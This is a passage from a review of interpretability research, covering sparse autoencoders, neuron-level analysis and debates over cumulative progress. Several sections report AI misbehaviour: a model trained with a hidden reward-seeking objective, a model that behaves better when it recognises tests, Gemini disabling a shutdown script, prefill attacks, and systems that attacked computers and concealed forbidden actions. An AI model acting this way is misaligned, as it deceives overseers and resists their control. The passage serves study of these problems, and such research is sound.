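The evidence so far refutes the claim that an SAE's latents are the network's true units. If they were, a second run on the same data should find most of them again, and a larger dictionary should not break them up. Some of the most stable latents may still correspond to real units, and a future design might do better. The evidence does not settle whether superposition is real, because absorption can occur even when all feature directions are perpendicular.

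### Detecting harmful requests

Many researchers would accept these problems if SAEs helped with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected that a probe built from a few meaningful latents would not pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some with "jailbreaks" (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to put a dangerous-looking text into capitals.

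An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is guessing. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data well. About 20 latents could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

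The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the real activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues did not claim to know why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or their SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly. Afterwards, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority.

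A single task could have been a bad match for the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to recognising which sport an athlete plays. They focused on conditions where they thought interpretable latents should help, such as very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed inputs.

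To test SAE probes on plentiful clean data and on scarce or unbalanced data, the researchers simulated a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, picks whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final score. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes were chosen more often but didn't improve the average score. For wrong labels and changed inputs, where validation data is a poor guide, the researchers compared single probes directly, and ordinary logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes.

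These results were more negative than the team's earlier report. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The team had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes the negative results more credible.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it. Its lists of 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of public SAEs for two Gemma models, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

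Another language model scored steering by rating each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into gibberish.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
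|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The labelled latents were worse at detection than a program that counted words. Much of this shortfall came from the labels, because using the training examples to choose a latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where prompting scored more than five times as high.

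In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted Wu and colleagues. They matched latents to the tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and discarded latents that had little influence on the model's output. The remaining latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 on AxBench, but worse than prompting. So Wu and colleagues had underestimated what some latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between latents and tags, which is an easier test than steering towards any concept a user might want.

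### Finding what nobody thought to look for

These comparisons all begin with a concept that someone has already named. The best-known reply from supporters is the title of a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher who has a concept and labelled examples can train a probe to detect it, and it would be surprising if an SAE's general dictionary did better. But an SAE needs no labels and can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of.

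Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They fixed the data before running the comparison, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's better result. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but they could get similar results by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

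Latents have also helped people remove a shortcut from a classifier. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues in which a classifier had learned to tell professions apart from data where gender revealed the answer. A person inspected the 67 latents that mattered most in a small Pythia model and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents had no effect. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so this task didn't need an SAE.

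*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), also led by Marks, is the most ambitious test of discovery. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, doing whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would reward, even when this did not help the user. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed to find it.

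This shows that SAEs can contribute to a kind of investigation that matters for safety. It can't show how much they contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, and searching that data by meaning was a good alternative to using an SAE. The design is still valuable because the researchers planted the answer themselves and could check whether a tool found it. Researchers usually can't score a tool for finding unknown concepts, since nobody has a list of what it should have found.

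These results refine the claim that latents are useful. Simpler methods have usually been better for detecting or steering towards a concept that people can already name. Latents help people notice things they weren't looking for, but when researchers tried hard to find a simpler way to notice the same thing, they often succeeded.

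## The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because they had concluded that single neurons were too tangled to study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that conclusion, argued that it was mostly mistaken.

### Why researchers left neurons

*Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on circuits, reported two awkward findings about the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one circuit, a clear car detector passed its signal to neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

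Suppose, for example, that three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog, and a car activates all three. A later neuron that adds up their activations gets 1 for a dog and 3 for a car, so a cut-off at 2 picks out the cars. The three neurons can then represent four concepts, as long as several breeds rarely appear in the same picture.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can produce this sort of overlap. In one experiment, a small network had to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons, and it overlapped the features once they were rare enough. But the researchers had invented the features, so the experiment couldn't show that networks trained on photographs or text do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells the experiment for lay readers.

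*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in a one-layer language model scored 0 on its 14-point scale, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

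SAEs seemed to confirm the diagnosis in InceptionV1 itself. The network has neurons that detect curves at various angles, but the series has gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used SAEs to find curve detectors that filled some of the gaps and to split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. Superposition predicts this, but the evidence is not decisive because an SAE can also split something that the network uses as a whole.

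### The car circuit reread

Cammarata co-wrote both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL study, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposed to be stored. He also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

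As 高 (2026) explains in the Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the "dog" neurons turned out to respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. Cammarata's team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and found that the car signal passes through these neurons to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. The original mistake came from the software researchers used to see what a neuron responds to, which searched for an image that activated it strongly. Because the training photographs included far more dogs than cars, the search tended to get stuck on images of dogs.

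Cammarata also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat activate it too, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation.

The correction to the car circuit is the more convincing of the two, because ablation can test whether any later neuron uses the combination. The V shape is a looser idea, since it has to cover the cat legs that the neuron also responds to, and a person can see a V in many things. An outside team could test it by drawing plain V shapes and circles and predicting the neuron's response to each.

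### A better-built InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the hardest to interpret, with almost no neurons that were easy to understand. Cammarata blames the architecture. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular cars.

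"Easy to interpret" is a judgement, and Leavitt and Morcos had warned against trusting appealing pictures. But a rise from almost none to almost all is hard to explain by wishful thinking alone, and Cammarata has put the network online for anyone to browse.

When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they seemed to be spreading into neighbouring concepts rather than picking up unrelated ones.

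Another experiment was meant to force superposition. According to 高, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a network combines unrelated features in the same neuron when it has too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each had a clear but broad role. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

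That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Features can overlap only if they seldom occur together, and curves and circles appear in most photographs, so even someone who believes in superposition need not expect it here. Squeezing a layer that represents rare features would be a better test.

### One main job

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in this model. Counting poles separately raises the 90% figure, because a neuron that stood for Colorado when positive and cooking when negative would count as two poles with one main job each, although most people would have called it polysemantic in 2020.

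Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers are imprecise. They depend on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and above all on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. The strongest activations of one neuron are about the Titanic, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. The tools can also mislead researchers. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until the team noticed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". In the small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

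He thinks most of what still looks polysemantic is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The danger is that someone can connect almost any two things in enough steps. An illustration in 高's report goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and broccoli. Such a flexible explanation is easy to vary, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Cammarata answers that he can now watch neurons grow during training. This does constrain the explanation, because the steps have to appear in the right order. Researchers could also run a simple control by pairing responses from different neurons at random and asking people to link them. If people found equally convincing paths between the random pairs, the paths proposed for real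 neurons would be worthless as evidence.

### Can the descriptions predict anything?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) went back to neurons in language models before Cammarata did. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

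Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability the model gives the correct token would fall by roughly 6% on a geometric average.

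This shows that the strong activations account for most of the effect, which justifies giving the weak ones less attention. It provides little evidence about superposition, which also requires that only a few features are active at a time.

The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

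Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the team tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** a language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation:** it predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
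- **Writing new text:** it composed passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes for an easy test. Suppose the language model is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000. In ordinary text, the model would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. The explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons also looked good until Huang, Geiger and colleagues wrote sentences designed to expose their errors. The simulation result is better evidence because it measures the effect on the network. The new passages do test a prediction about unseen inputs, but they can't show what else activates the neuron.

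Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, which matter more to the claim about neurons than any of the percentages. A random direction mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If such mixtures had modes as few and as clear as those of single neurons, this pattern would come from the text or the method, and neurons would deserve no special status. A similar problem has already appeared with SAEs, where dictionaries with nearly random entries were almost as readable as trained ones.

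### What a neuron adds

Most earlier studies asked what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what it contributes. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A neuron with activation a adds

a · v

to the transformer's running list of numbers, where v is a list that training fixes for that neuron. To translate v into words, they used the J-lens, which averages, over many positions in many texts, how small changes inside the model affect what it goes on to say.

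The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. By switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers, they also found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for things related to that fact.

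Whether a neuron seems to have a single function can depend on whether researchers look at what activates it or what it adds. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it mix computer security with the Bible, but it adds the same word in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

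Because v never changes, a neuron that served two unrelated purposes should usually add traces of both, so the 1% figure is evidence against arbitrary packing. But the figure is only as reliable as the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the lens's average, and they have developed a version that discards the worst of them.

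Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

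SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers at detection, so neurons share the weakness that made researchers lose faith in SAEs. But using neurons doesn't require training an SAE. Anthropic's support is also less independent than it may seem, because Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* gives an idea of how much money is at stake.

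### From 1.7% to 90%

GPT-2 XL's weights are the same as they were in 2023, so its neurons can't have become clearer. At least three other things changed between the two estimates. Researchers studied a newer and much larger model. They replaced GPT-4's guesses from a handful of texts with agents that run experiments. They also changed the criterion from how well a short explanation predicts a neuron's activations to whether a pole has one main function, allowing for related secondary ones.

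For InceptionV1, Cammarata partly separated these causes. The new architecture made the last layer legible, so the model mattered, but better tools also changed the interpretation of the original network's best-known neurons. For language models, we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the procedures. Researchers could find out by applying the 2026 procedure to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 procedure to Qwen3-32B. If about 90% of GPT-2 XL's poles also turned out to have one main job, the fault was in the earlier tests rather than the neurons.

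### Bigger models and stranger texts

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's pruning test on 23 open models. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

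| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also excludes one expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type. The group has not yet checked whether this also holds for the model Goodfire used, and thinks it may not.

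This shows that a complete account of even one token would involve a very long list of neurons, but not that individual neurons are hard to interpret. The 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues found are enough to account for one narrow choice between verb forms, which is much easier than accounting for everything the model predicts.

The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons, citing a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum user called testingthewaters argues that a theory's value lies in how well it works in novel situations, and asks what was in the text that Goodfire used. The user suggests trying patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known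 to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks, and, as a baseline, checking whether we learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

This is the strongest objection, because safety researchers care most about unusual inputs. A neuron that means "Titanic" in a billion ordinary sentences could do something else in a jailbreak, and neither a high score on ordinary text nor an average over all text would reveal the difference.

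Other critics think the essay oversells what has been achieved. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be accurate, because a person can understand every word in a book and still not follow the argument.

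### Correction, recovery or circle?

The car circuit looks like a straightforward case of correction. Cammarata examined the same network more closely and found that a specific claim about it was false. The correction took six years. In that time, researchers did a great deal of work based on the superposition hypothesis, and few of them seem to have re-examined its founding example.

Recursive generalization is closer to a lost result that was later recovered. The idea first appeared in 2021, in a subsection of the paper on CLIP's neurons, and Cammarata himself describes that passage as forgotten. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers kept working on neurons throughout.

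Researchers have returned to neurons with methods they didn't have when they moved away from them. Arora and colleagues took circuit tracing, which others had developed using learned features, and applied it to neurons. Goodfire's simulation test is related to the ablation score from the GPT-2 XL project. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* already builds on the new work, basing a steering method on the finding that circuits of neurons are sparse. The dictionaries of latents may turn out to have been a detour, but the methods developed around them are still useful.

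Superposition has lost its best-known example but has not been refuted. Some overlap is unavoidable, at least in the running list of numbers that passes between layers. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 numbers to represent each one, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers don't yet know whether networks also pack unrelated things into the same neurons, or how often. Finding another circuit like the supposed car circuit, with a later neuron that demonstrably uses the combination, would be strong evidence that they do. It would be evidence against this if neurons clearly beat random directions in a blind labelling study, including on strange text and on passages written to make the descriptions fail. The inneratom group has promised a labelling study of the 90% claim.

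Anthropic's main interpretability team may not be the one to settle what a network's parts are. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable parts, and towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. There are good reasons for the shift, including that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. But if other teams do the same, researchers could stop working on the question before anyone answers it.

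## The arguments for and against cumulative progress

People who agree about nearly all of this history still draw opposite conclusions from it. Most rely on one of four arguments, each with a doubtful premise that its supporters tend not to state.

### Will the next method fail too?

The pessimistic argument starts from the record on random networks:

1. Saliency maps, probes and SAEs all gave plausible results on networks that had learned nothing.
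2. The next family of methods will resemble them in whatever made this happen.
3. So the next family will probably give plausible results on such networks too.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a pessimistic induction. Laudan used one to argue that a theory's success is poor evidence of its truth, since many successful theories had turned out to be false. Three cases are a small sample, but they are still evidence. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then see three failures in three tries, the chance of a fourth is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, by Laplace's rule of succession.

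That figure is too harsh because it treats each family as a complete failure. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, and SAEs recovered a chess board from a trained network but not from a random one. In each case, only a particular inference failed, such as the inference that a readable latent reflects something the network had learned. The failures also share a known cause, which is that a random network passes on much of the structure of its input. Researchers can check for this, so the failure rate could fall.

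The delay between a new method and its first control experiment has generally become shorter, as we would expect if researchers had learned to check their methods.

| Method | Introduced | Control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | Random networks, 2018 | 5 years |
| Probes | 2015 | Random networks, 2018 | 3 years |
| SAEs on a one-layer language model | October 2023 | Random network, October 2023 | None |
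| SAEs on larger language models | 2023 | Random networks, 2025 | More than a year |
| Neurons, after their 2026 revival | October 2026 | Random directions, November 2026 | About a month |

Unlike the others, the control for neurons tests whether neurons are special within a trained network, not whether training made a difference.

Anthropic ran the 2018 control on SAEs at the start, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, although critics assume nobody did. The result was reassuring. The comparison on larger networks had to wait until 2025, probably because researchers were busy improving a different score. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with few active latents. Researchers can improve that score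 without checking whether the latents reflect training. The team felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

Even in that respect, SAEs were worse than they looked. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one SAE into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers obscured this by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale. Suppose ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss from 2.3 to 2.0. An SAE that raises the loss back to 2.3 undoes the benefit of the extra compute, although the loss is only 15% higher. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. So researchers had a control available but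 had not agreed on what an SAE had to achieve.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) objects to dismissing a whole research area because of its record. Researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and anyone generalizing from their early failures would have given up on them. Potts would rather judge each interpretability claim separately. This is good advice, but the comparison with neural networks is weaker than it seems, because people mostly remember the dismissed ideas that later succeeded.

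Potts also lists findings that improved AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was then the best on ImageNet. This is a useful counterexample because the method comes from the same family and period as the early saliency maps. In another of Potts's examples, researchers studied the limits of the original scheme transformers used to track word order and found others that helped models handle much longer texts. Potts counts this as interpretability "in a broad sense", but if any careful analysis of a model qualifies, the field can take credit for most of the progress in AI.

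### Do researchers learn from their mistakes?

Optimists reply that interpretability researchers found most of these faults themselves. Later work can avoid each fault they find, so researchers learn even when a method works less well than hoped.

Insiders produced much of the damaging evidence. People who had built SAEs published some of the most negative results about them, and Cammarata overturned an example he had helped to make famous. But outsiders had doubts much earlier. Dan Hendrycks left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 because he was sceptical of it, and in 2025 he and Laura Hiscott published a critique, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Replying to Google DeepMind, Hendrycks called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". He suggested that a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah had helped to keep the approach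 dominant for years.

Hendrycks deserves credit for the forecast. If he is right about the culture, the field corrected itself later than it could have because doubters had too little influence. Still, no one could have known from general scepticism that induction heads would hold up better than the car circuit. Researchers learned this from experiments, most of them run by people who believed in the approach.

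The weaker premise is that finding a fault changes what researchers do next. Finding one may only lead to more published criticism. The best evidence that practice has changed is a new method designed from the start to avoid an old mistake, and a few such methods now exist.

One example concerns the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, in which the successful teams relied partly on the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested a new tool on a similar problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Agents with the tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the training data.

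Their tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so information has to pass through words that a person can read. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings with independent methods.

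*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and that the model writing it may make up thoughts the network never had. This is a serious worry because training does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Independent checks help where researchers run them. Comparing the results with those from a random network would also help, because the tool might produce a sensible description even of a network that had learned nothing.

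Shone and Dunlap's first report on practical uses is a second example, because it compared neurons with the obvious alternatives. The best-known comparisons of this kind for SAEs came more than a year after the first SAE papers.

These lessons seem to spread mainly when the same people move on to new projects. Subhash Kantamneni led the study that tried SAE probes on 113 tasks, then co-led the work on written descriptions, which Samuel Marks, who led the hidden-objective study, co-authored. Josh Engels worked on the 113-task study and then co-wrote the Google DeepMind post. Elsewhere, old mistakes persist. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* misread the randomisation test seven years after the test appeared.

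Some leading teams have learned, but a few favourable examples can't show that the whole field has. Researchers could test this by sampling papers that introduce a method and measuring the share each year that include both a null model and a simple alternative. If that share has barely risen since 2018, the optimists' account applies only to a small group of researchers.

### Do findings outlive the models they describe?

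Developers replace their leading models within months, while a thorough check of one finding can take years. Researchers published the IOI circuit in GPT-2 in 2022 and most of the hard tests of it in 2024, when the model was five years old. If findings apply only to the models they came from, most will be obsolete before anyone has checked them thoroughly, and later researchers will have little reliable work to build on.

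Newer models are also harder to study. Google DeepMind reports that most existing techniques work poorly on long written reasoning and on agents that use tools over many steps. An attribution graph covers the computation behind one output word, but an agent may write thousands of words and read the results of its own actions before it does anything of interest.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced AI. But he worried that extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore supported restrictions on selling chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability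 researchers time to catch up.

The argument against cumulative progress is much weaker if findings can carry over to new models. Claims about an algorithm, such as the steps of the IOI circuit, carry over much better than claims about a numbered attention head. Claims about a particular neuron may fall in between. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so a description of a neuron may still be useful after fine-tuning.

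Methods can remain useful even when researchers turn to an entirely different object of study. Researchers had used layer-wise relevance propagation to make saliency maps for image classifiers. It is now part of the J++ lens, an improved version of the J-lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey built for language models. The J++ lens identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original J-lens.

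Results showing that an inference is invalid may last the longest, because no future model will make the inference valid. One such inference is that a network uses whatever information a probe can accurately read from its activations.

Nanda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that when researchers study a model very different from future systems, the lasting contribution is usually the method. For example, the team used SAEs to show that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. They now value that work more as evidence that SAEs can reveal something unexpected than for what it showed about hallucination.

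For the same reason, the team prefers not to study toy models or GPT-2 small, whose quirks may not generalise. But researchers have checked their explanations most thoroughly in those models, where experiments take little compute. If everyone moves to the newest models, the findings will be more relevant but harder to verify.

Methods can go out of date too. A "prefill attack" makes a model continue an answer that already begins with words such as "My secret is". One commenter on the post expected this to stop working as models became better at detecting it. Nanda preferred to study problems that occur in real models, such as awareness of being tested, rather than build artificial models to imitate future ones.

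Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming outdated in a similar way. The Google DeepMind team recommended it as one of the first things to try, and used it to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers said clearly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

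A year later, Lindsey cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to understand it, but may therefore be among the first methods to fail, which would make methods that examine a model's internals more valuable.

The gap in speed between development and checking could also narrow. AI agents already do much of the replication work, and better models should replicate results better. But even fast agents won't help outside researchers check claims about commercial models whose internals they can't access.

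### Why two laboratories changed course

One argument against cumulative progress is that researchers who know a project from the inside can tell whether it is working, and tend to leave if it isn't. Two of the interpretability teams best placed to judge, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. On this argument, they moved because they no longer think the project is working.

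The Google DeepMind team said it made this move because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and because models had started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and awareness of being tested. The team also thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might be only two to five years away, so it highly valued research that would be useful soon. It now measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are problems in today's models that stand in for the ones it expects later.

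The Google DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The Google DeepMind team noted that the direction might contain something that causes misbehaviour by itself, but doubted this.

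In his August 2025 defence, Potts admitted that he had no success story for interpretability in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to examine the model's internals. The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes close to such a story, but Google DeepMind classes it as a use of a model's internals rather than an advance in understanding them. It is therefore better evidence that the tools are useful than that explanations are accumulating.

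In its post, the Google DeepMind team openly answers the question "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe?" and then concedes that, strictly speaking, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". In the post, the team still describes ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't rule out that it could succeed with more time.

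Anthropic's case is different because the first reasons Lindsey gives, in December 2026, are about what safety work now requires. Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and researchers needed to find out why. Models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Neither reason implies that taking networks apart had failed, and the team is continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

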